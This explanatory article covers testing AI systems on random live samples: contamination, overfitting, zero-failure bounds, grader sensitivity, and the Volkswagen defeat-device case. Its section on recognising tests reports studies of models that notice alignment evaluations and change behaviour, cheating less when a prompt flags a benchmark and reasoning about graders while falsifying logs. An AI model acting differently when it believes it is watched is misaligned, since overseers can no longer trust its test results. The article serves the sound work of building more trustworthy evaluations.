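# Testing AI systems on random samples from real environments

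## How fixed tests get overfitted and what live sampling changes

Most evaluations of AI systems use a prepared list of questions or tasks. An alternative is to sample test situations at random from the setting where the system will work, such as real roads, newly published programming problems, or users' conversations from the previous week. Regulators, researchers and AI companies have all used such samples, mainly because a system can do well on a list the system's developers know and much worse on other tasks.

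Suppose a rail company builds a chatbot for passengers and checks each new version against the same 200 questions. After a year of adjustments, the chatbot answers 195 of them correctly, but it gets a third of real passengers' questions wrong. Real passengers misspell station names, ask two things at once, and want refunds for a strike that began that morning. Part of the gap was there on the first day, because whoever wrote the list guessed badly about what passengers ask. The rest grew over the year, because the developers fixed only the problems that the 200 questions exposed.

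The 200 questions are a fixed suite, a set of test items that stays the same across evaluations. The live environment is the real setting in which people use the system, here the actual passengers and late trains. An operational profile lists the situations a system encounters in that environment and how often each occurs. John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced the term to software testing in 1993. The chatbot's profile might be 40% questions about delays, 25% questions about refunds, and one message in a hundred thousand reporting a child on the tracks.

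Testers have to draw samples from an actual list or stream, called the sampling frame, because they can't sample an operational profile directly. If the rail company uses last month's chat logs, its frame leaves out passengers who telephoned, those who gave up before typing anything, and whatever happens next month. A coverage claim, meaning a statement about how much of the operational profile a test result covers, can therefore be no better than the sampling frame.

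A system overfits to a test when it scores better on the test than on the wider set of situations the test is meant to represent. This can happen because test items leak into training, because developers keep using the same score to choose among versions, or because the system recognises the test, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Leaked test items

Language models learn from text collected from the web. A benchmark, a public test set with an agreed way of scoring, typically goes online with its answers. People copy it into code repositories, discuss it in forums and write up solutions. Crawlers collect these copies, and training on them makes a model more likely to give the right answer, whether or not it could have worked it out. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly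 Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists other causes besides scraping the benchmark's own files: blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems, question-and-answer collections used in later rounds of training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher rank. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

Contamination is common. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, collect earlier audits, among them one in which the makers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and another that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, for Meta's Llama 2. Those figures count exposure, though, and exposure need not raise a score by much. A better measure of the damage is a clean twin of the test.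 Zhang and colleagues wrote one in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Al-Lawati and colleagues report that accuracy on it was up to 13% lower for popular model families such as Mistral. (Zhang's team lowered that maximum to 8% in a later version.)

Reddy M and Karmakar looked for memorised questions more directly. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Then they removed one wrong answer from each question and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time. Some wrong answers are easy to guess, such as the next number in an obvious series, but that rate is still hard to explain without prior exposure. Their rewording experiment is weaker evidence. Average accuracy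 fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when questions described their subject indirectly instead of naming it. However, GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own score on the plain paraphrases rose by nine points, so the rewriting may have changed how hard the questions were. All six models are also old now.

### Repeated looks at one score

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing its questions. A system's score on a finite test depends on both its true accuracy and luck, so a developer who tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting partly for luck.

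Take a test of 1,000 questions and 100 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% right in the long run. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 100 independent draws lands on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the winner scores roughly 83%, the developer announces 83%, and users get 80%. (Versions of one model share many of their mistakes, which makes the real inflation smaller.)

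Overfitting gets worse when each new version builds on what earlier scores revealed. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, demonstrates this for machine-learning competitions in which the organisers keep the answers secret and publish scores. A contestant in a yes-or-no competition submits random guesses, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and takes a majority vote among those sets. Each kept set is, by luck, right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions against 10,000 hidden answers, the vote scores about 57% on those answers but 50% on any others, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject. The advantage on the hidden answers grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to answers.

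Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less about each submission's score. The organiser compares each submission with the best so far and announces a new, rounded score only if the improvement exceeds a set margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score again and can't tell which random guesses were slightly lucky. For k submissions and n hidden answers, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with the number of attempts. The guarantee covers only the current best score, and the other entrants learn little about how they did.

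Cynthia Dwork and colleagues solved a more general version of the problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A holdout is data that an analyst keeps back from training in order to check the result. In their scheme, the analyst can query the holdout only through an algorithm, which computes the answer to each question on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout answer with random noise added. Only disagreements count toward the limit on reusing the holdout, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions before needing new data. Dwork's team tested this on data whose labels were coin flips, where no method can truly beat 50% accuracy. Reusing an ordinary holdout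 to select variables produced an apparent accuracy above 60%, while the reusable holdout gave about 50%.

Both schemes assume that future cases will resemble the held-back ones. Neither would have helped the rail company with its strike.

The best-known evidence suggests that repeated looks at a test set do less harm in practice than the theory might imply. For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. A similar replication on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, produced drops of 3 to 15 points.

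The rankings suggest that overfitting was not the main cause of this drop. If researchers had mostly been fitting the quirks of the old photographs, the newest and most heavily tuned classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, and the rankings should have changed. Instead, the rankings largely held, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its photographs. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. A fixed test can therefore keep ranking systems correctly long after its absolute scores have stopped describing performance elsewhere. However, this finding is about image classifiers with a separate,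 known training set. The test could not leak to them through web-scale training data, and they could not reason about whether a photograph came from a test.

### Recognising the test

Current language models can reason about whether they are being tested. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how a model behaves. It matters most in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by tempting it to misbehave. The scenario may contain an invented company, a suspiciously convenient password, or a task that makes little sense for a real customer. A model can infer from such cues that it is being graded and choose the action it expects to score well, so the evaluators record behaviour that may not occur outside the test. This can happen even when the scenario is new and the developer has never seen a score.

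In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), attributes the figure to one pre-release test and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior, so the 96% can't be read as the share of cases in which the test result was wrong.

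Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold on this score, against 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

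In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) took a programming-style environment with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

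*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did make a difference. A correct description moved the results substantially in one direction, and an incorrect one moved them in the other. The two studies may be compatible, since the line that peralice added identifies behaviour as the thing being measured, which comes close to stating the objective. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a staged test can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on what the model thinks the graders want.

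Training can make a model more likely to voice awareness of being tested, even if its developers don't intend it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines a part of the o3 model's training that was aimed at capabilities and contained no alignment scenarios. During that part, the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model get a high grade, so training that rewards high grades may favour such reasoning.

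Voiced awareness also covers only what a model writes down. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, OpenAI found reasoning about graders or oversight in 54.9% of samples late in that stretch of training and in 2.7% of samples from the released o3. Misconduct also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 now behaved well for the intended reasons or had stopped mentioning the graders.

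### Random, fresh, hidden and live

A test built to avoid these problems may be random, fresh, hidden or live. These properties prevent different problems, though people often treat them as one.

A random test draws its items by chance from the sampling frame, so the tester can't pick cases that are easy to write or flattering to the product. Random selection also lets the tester calculate how far the sample's result may be from the result for the whole frame. Alone, it blocks none of the routes to overfitting, since items drawn from a leaked question bank or a set of staged scenarios are still leaked or staged. Making a new draw for every evaluation weakens the effect of repeated testing if the bank is large, because a version that was lucky on one draw is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the next.

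Fresh items prevent leakage because they are newer than the model's training data. This protection is imperfect when a new question closely resembles an old one, and it is temporary because this month's questions end up in next year's training data. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that constantly replacing the questions also takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare a model with its predecessors, since a change in the score may come from the questions.

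Hiding test items from the developer stops it from training on them or fixing failures on them one by one. It also protects against repeated looks, but only if the evaluator limits the scores it releases, since Blum and Hardt's contestant exploited the scores without seeing any answers. Hiding items helps against leakage for as long as they stay secret. It doesn't prevent recognition, because a model can identify a staged scenario that its developer has never read. It also makes results harder for outsiders to check.

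Live items are the main defence against a model recognising that it is being tested, because requests from real customers carry no signs of having been staged. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. The protection weakens if testers copy a live case into a simulated setting, where a missing file or a tool that returns odd results can reveal the test. Live items also don't prevent leakage if the developer has already trained on the same conversations, or overfitting if a team reruns one saved batch until the score goes up.

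Practical tests combine these properties to different degrees. Road tests measure a car's exhaust, or count a self-driving car's crashes, in ordinary traffic. Software like Volkswagen's, which detected the laboratory test cycle, has no fixed cycle to detect there. Refilled benchmarks replace their questions every few weeks or months with ones written after the models' training data ends, so the questions are new but still look like exam questions. Tests on live traffic use what users are actually asking. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results, while OpenAI replays recent conversations through an unreleased candidate model and also checks how often the model takes them for a test. Rotating red teams bring in new people or programs to make a system fail, so that developers can't prepare for one familiar set of attacks. Because attackers look for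 weaknesses, their success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter one.

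## What a random sample can prove about coverage

When testers search a random sample for serious failures, they often find none. Suppose the rail company's testers draw 300,000 conversations at random, and a grader (a person or program that judges the answers) finds nothing wrong in any of them. The company can't conclude that its chatbot never fails, because a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations would still produce a sample with no failures about three times in four. But the company can set an upper limit on the failure rate.

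### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the share of all conversations in which the chatbot fails. A randomly drawn conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

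(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 300,000 conversations contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3, so the bound rises to about 1 in 65,000.

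The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires first specifying how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

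Other fields have used this formula for decades. When none of the n patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the drug company reports 3/n as the upper limit on the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this practice to regulators' requirements. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports a similar use in testing the computer system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. If all 5,000 runs finish without a failure, that claim holds at 99% confidence.

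Public safety tests for language models are usually smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the bound for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them may still fail on as many as 1 in 174 such requests. Kaur also calculates how often a flawed model would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
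|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 randomly sampled requests is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The two entries of 36.8% illustrate a converse result. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that if a system fails with probability p below 0.1, then 1/p random samples will contain no failures with probability at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%. For rare failures, that probability is close to 37%, because (1 − p)^(1/p) approaches 1/e as p shrinks. About 1/p samples therefore can't reliably distinguish a system that fails with probability p from one that never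 fails. Tripling the sample reduces the chance of seeing no failures to about 5%, in line with the zero-failure bound.

### Estimating and comparing failure rates

Estimating a failure rate takes much more data than putting an upper bound on it. If a sample contains x failures, the standard deviation of that count is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. To get that fraction down to 20%, testers need (1.96/0.20)², or about 96 failures. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses this calculation. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations produces 96 failures in about 9.6 million conversations, 32 times as many as the 300,000 failure-free conversations that gave the bound.

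A sample with one or two failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, though a looser one. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so 300,000 conversations would support a claim that the rate is at most 1.6 in 100,000. Bishop and Povyakalo note that if a nuclear protection system fails once during its test, engineers correct the software and start the whole test again, rather than fixing the fault and counting the original sample as clean.

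Comparing two versions is harder still, because two samples without failures don't show which version fails less often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a base model and a version trained further on safe examples, where 2,000 outputs from either model typically contained no failures. The samples gave an upper limit on each model's failure rate but couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. Even when failures are common, comparisons take large samples. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

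### Coverage by frequency and coverage by list

The zero-failure bound applies to a system's overall failure rate, which is the average of its failure rates in each kind of situation, weighted by how often that kind occurs. A very rare kind of situation adds almost nothing to the overall rate, even if the system fails in it every time.

In the rail company's operational profile, one message in 100,000 reports a child on the tracks. If each conversation is a single message, a random sample of 300,000 will contain about three such reports, with a 5% chance of containing none. A chatbot that mishandled every such report, and made no other mistakes, would have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the rate that the clean sample cannot rule out.

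The company can also apply the rule of 3/n to a single kind of situation, as drug regulators do for patients of a certain age or sex. To show that the chatbot mishandles fewer than 1% of reports of a child on the tracks, testers need about 300 such reports, all handled correctly. A random sample would need about 30 million conversations to contain that many, unless the testers draw dangerous situations more often than they occur.

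A more modest goal is to show that every reasonably common kind of situation came up at least once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a version of the rule of three for M known kinds. If α is the accepted risk of error (here 0.05), the limit on how common an unseen kind can be is

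ln(M/α)/n

With 1,000 kinds and 300,000 conversations, this comes to about 1 in 30,000, so the company can be 95% confident that every kind more common than that appeared in the sample. Colombi and colleagues derive somewhat tighter limits by using the observed counts. They also prove that nobody can set a useful limit of this sort before looking at the data if the number of kinds has no known maximum, which is the more realistic case for open-ended conversation.

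Engineers who test self-driving cars often measure coverage over a list of scenarios instead. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe the simplest such measure, which divides the number of scenarios in which tests found the car safe by the number required for the conditions it is built for. A car that passes 970 of 1,000 required scenarios has 97% coverage, whether the other 30 occur every day or once in ten years. They warn that mileage can be deceptive, since repeated trips along a quiet highway add miles but hardly any new scenarios.

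With a scenario list, testers try rare cases that a random sample would probably miss. But without the frequency of each scenario, nobody can turn 97% coverage into a failure rate, and the figure leaves out every scenario that nobody thought to list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers may tune a car to the listed scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence about similar ones. A scenario list therefore has the same risk of overfitting as other fixed suites.

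### Estimating what the sample missed

A random sample also contains evidence about how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use this evidence while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of draws. The result is approximately the share of future draws that will belong to types not yet seen.

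For example, if testers sort 1,000 conversations by type and find 12 types with only one conversation each, they can expect about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of future conversations to be of types missing from the sample. This is because if they removed each conversation in turn and looked for its type among the other 999, they would fail to find it 12 times out of 1,000, and a new conversation should be of an unseen type about as often. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n for a sample of n conversations, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

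*STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by generating large numbers of inputs in search of errors. If a run exposes no error, *STADS* uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability that an error within the fuzzer's reach remains undiscovered. Conversations are harder to sort into types than software behaviour. Testers who separate refund questions about strikes, floods and missed connections will find many more types that appear only once than testers who file them all under "refunds", so their estimate of the unseen share will be higher.

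*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution of types. The unseen share is also only a total, so, as Colombi and colleagues point out, it doesn't by itself distinguish one fairly common missing type from many extremely rare ones. The 1.2% could consist of a dozen types that each make up 0.1% of use, or of 12,000 types that each occur once in a million conversations. Another 10,000 conversations would reveal practically all of the dozen, but only about 1% of the 12,000.

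The Good-Turing estimate measures the share of use that falls into types the sample missed, not how often the system fails. If none of the 1,000 conversations contained a failure, the zero-failure bound would already put the failure rate at no more than 0.3% of use, including failures in the missed types. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep sampling and for judging how much risk the company would face if unfamiliar types became more common.

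### Clustered draws and missed failures

The derivation of 3/n requires independent draws and a grader that notices every failure. Live tests of AI systems often fall short on both.

Draws aren't independent if they come in clusters. Instead of drawing 300,000 separate conversations, the rail company might draw 30,000 passengers and read ten conversations from each. One passenger's conversations resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

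n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of draws per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With ten conversations per passenger and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300,000 conversations then count as roughly 158,000, and the bound rises to 1.9 in 100,000. With a correlation of 1, they count as only 30,000, and the bound is 1 in 10,000. Kaur warns that effective sample size is only a rough guide for rare failures. An exact calculation needs a model in which the failure rate varies between clusters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds for testers who doubt that their draws are independent but can't measure the correlation. These bounds account for that doubt.

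Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

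A grader that misses failures weakens the bound in a different way. If the grader catches only a share s of failures, a random conversation produces a detected failure with probability ps instead of p. Replacing p with ps in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(sn)

A grader that catches half of all failures therefore doubles the bound, from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Veterinary scientists make the same adjustment when they test a sample of animals to show that a herd or country is free of a disease, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes.

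Automated graders can be far worse than that. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a system that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, the system's automatic check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers identified. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A sensitivity of 2/9 would raise the bound on 300,000 clean conversations to 4.5 in 100,000. But with only nine problems, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 6% to 55%. The bound is 16 in 100,000 at the low end of that interval, and there is no bound if the sensitivity is zero.

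The test missed these failures in large part because of how the company had connected its software. The language model that read the conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 cases, but the pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes led to a fail. Testers should measure s for the verdict they actually count, by planting known failures or by having people review a random sample of the conversations that passed.

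Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard correction, which for failures becomes

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (s − false-alarm rate)

This correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. A grader that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000 would produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 conversations. If there are only a handful of real failures, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change the estimate by more than their total number, so having people check every flag is safer. The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the true rate can't be recovered from a flagged share of zero.

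### Changes in use and changes to the system

The bound applies to the situations that the testers sampled, but people may use the system differently later. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much such a distribution shift can raise the bound. For each class of use, they divide its share of later use by its share of the sample. The bound grows at most by a factor equal to the largest of these ratios. If refund questions rise from 25% to 50% of the chatbot's conversations, and no other class grows by a larger factor, the bound at most doubles.

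Growth in a small class can raise the bound much more. Bishop and Povyakalo take 3,000 clean tests, which give a bound of 1 in 1,000. Only six of those tests, or 0.2%, belong to a certain class. If that class grows to 10.2% of use, 51 times its share of the tests, the bound rises to about 5%. An exact calculation gives 4%, or 40 times the original bound, because six clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. Adding 300 tests of this class, a tenth of the original number, lowers the worst case to about 2.2 in 1,000. Testers who know which rare situations might become common can therefore limit the rise in the bound with relatively few extra tests.

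The ratio accounts for changes in how often each class occurs, but not for changes within a class. If passengers start asking about refunds by voice, and the transcripts are full of errors, the chatbot may fail more often on refund questions even if those questions make up the same share of use.

Where the sample contains no cases, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Kaur states the general principle that, without some assumption linking test situations to real ones, a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in use. Even very large samples have such gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, covered about 1.3 million conversations but left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates can't support a claim about how the models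 handle attachments.

The bound also stops applying when the system changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a developer changes a single line of a self-driving car's planning software, the mileage count must start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault. If the rail company's 300,000 clean conversations came from three successive versions, with 100,000 each, the current version has a bound of 3 in 100,000, and the next version will start with no bound.

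Engineers may find this too strict for a small edit, and sometimes they have good reasons to expect the same behaviour. Zhao, Salako and colleagues give the example of a car with a simple, separate safety system that stays the same while developers retrain the main software. If the safety system prevents most accidents, the accident rate may hardly change. But this argument depends on knowing the car's design, which the test miles don't supply. A language model has many parts that can change without a new version number, including its hidden instructions and the tools it can call.

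These losses roughly multiply. If clustering divides the effective sample size by 1.9, the grader catches half of all failures, and one class of use doubles, the upper bound on the failure rate from 300,000 clean conversations grows by a factor of 7.6, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 13,000.

### Stating the claim

Companies rarely publish enough detail for a reader to make these corrections. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another.

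A defensible coverage claim names the population, the period, the version, the measure, the bound and the confidence level:

> In [population] during [period], [version] had a rate of [failure, and how testers measured it] of at most [bound], with [confidence level].

For the rail company, this might become:

> With 95% confidence, version 4.2 gave dangerous safety advice in at most 1 in 80,000 text conversations in the company's app from 1 to 30 September, excluding those that passengers deleted. Testers drew 300,000 of these conversations independently at random and confirmed no failures. Their grader catches at least 80% of such failures.

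The bound is 1 in 80,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 because the grader may catch only 80% of failures (3/(0.8 × 300,000) = 1/80,000). The 80% should be a cautious lower limit on the grader's sensitivity, since an estimate from a small trial could be much too high. If the company needs to keep dangerous advice below 1 in 10 million, it should add that the sample is far too small to show this. To extend the claim to December or to version 4.3, the company needs either a new sample or a stated reason to expect the same failure rate.

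## Diesel cars: from a fixed laboratory cycle to tests on the road

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority has to certify that it meets the limits on exhaust gases. From 1990 until 2017, authorities based this decision on a single fixed laboratory drive, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The later scandal centred on the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. Between 2001 and 2015, the EU cut that limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. New diesels kept passing the test, but for most of that time their NOx emissions on the road hardly fell.

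### The laboratory cycle

For the NEDC, the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published speed trace for 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. The laboratory had to be warmer than 20 °C. Since every detail was public, any qualified laboratory could repeat the test and check the result, but carmakers could also prepare for it. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) lists some of their methods, such as adjusting the brakes, choosing the tyres and disabling the alternator. These mainly improved the fuel figures. Carmakers could also choose the company that ran the official test and rehearse as often as they liked.

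Makers had more to gain with NOx, because the equipment that removes it has drawbacks in daily use. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but produces more soot and wears out the soot filter sooner. A NOx trap stores the gas in a catalyst, and the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to empty it. Other cars inject a urea solution into the exhaust, and someone has to refill the tank. A maker could save fuel and reduce wear by running this equipment fully only under test conditions.

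Several makers reportedly did so. Empa's *Researchers find alarming NOx-emissions from diesel cars* (2017), from the Swiss federal materials laboratory, collects settings that the German press had reported:

| Cars | When exhaust treatment reportedly changed or stopped | Conditions of the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Some Audis and Fiats | After 22 minutes | The test lasted 20 minutes |
| Some Mercedes | Below 10 °C | Above 20 °C |
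| Some Opels | Below 17 °C | Above 20 °C |
| Some Opels | Above about 850 metres | The highest test laboratory stood at 700 metres |

Software with these settings doesn't have to detect a test. A 22-minute timer works because the test always lasts the same time. Empa considered it legal to switch off exhaust treatment to protect the engine, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that preventing wear doesn't justify doing so.

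Empa also borrows about a dozen cars a year from randomly selected owners and measures their emissions. One of them, a 2016 Renault Mégane, emitted up to 1,300 mg/km of NOx on the road. Three new diesels that Empa had tested by 2017 emitted between 600 and 1,400 mg/km in every phase of the trip, although all three had passed the laboratory test, which had a limit of 80 mg/km.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

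US law defines a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions such as preventing accidents. Early versions were crude. In the first half of the 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, because the official test took place with it off.

Volkswagen's device was software in the engine's computer. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs it from program files and technical documents, many of which car enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all four were within set ranges, as they usually were, it treated the drive as a test and kept the emission controls on.

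Then the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. A driver who follows an official speed trace covers the same distance by the same second every time, so each known test has its own curve of distance against time. The software stored an upper and a lower boundary around each curve. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of boundaries, the software ruled out a test and switched to its road settings. Later versions stored ten pairs. For three of them, the software also ruled out the corresponding test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

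The software treated each trip as a test until the evidence ruled that out, so it was very unlikely to use the road settings in a laboratory. The only drawback was that cars ran cleaner than necessary at the start of ordinary trips. Unlike evaluation awareness in AI models, this detection followed rules written by engineers, which investigators could eventually read. Contag and colleagues found potential devices of this kind in 406 of 926 program files, spanning eight years.

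A small on-road study had revealed the problem before anyone outside the industry read the code. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on planned routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and had two of the three tested in the state regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

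Only three hand-picked cars were tested, but they were enough to reveal the excess emissions because the software reduced the emission controls during practically all normal driving. Almost any long trip would have shown the excess. The measurements didn't show the cause, however. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) published the results in May, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen only 16 months later. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

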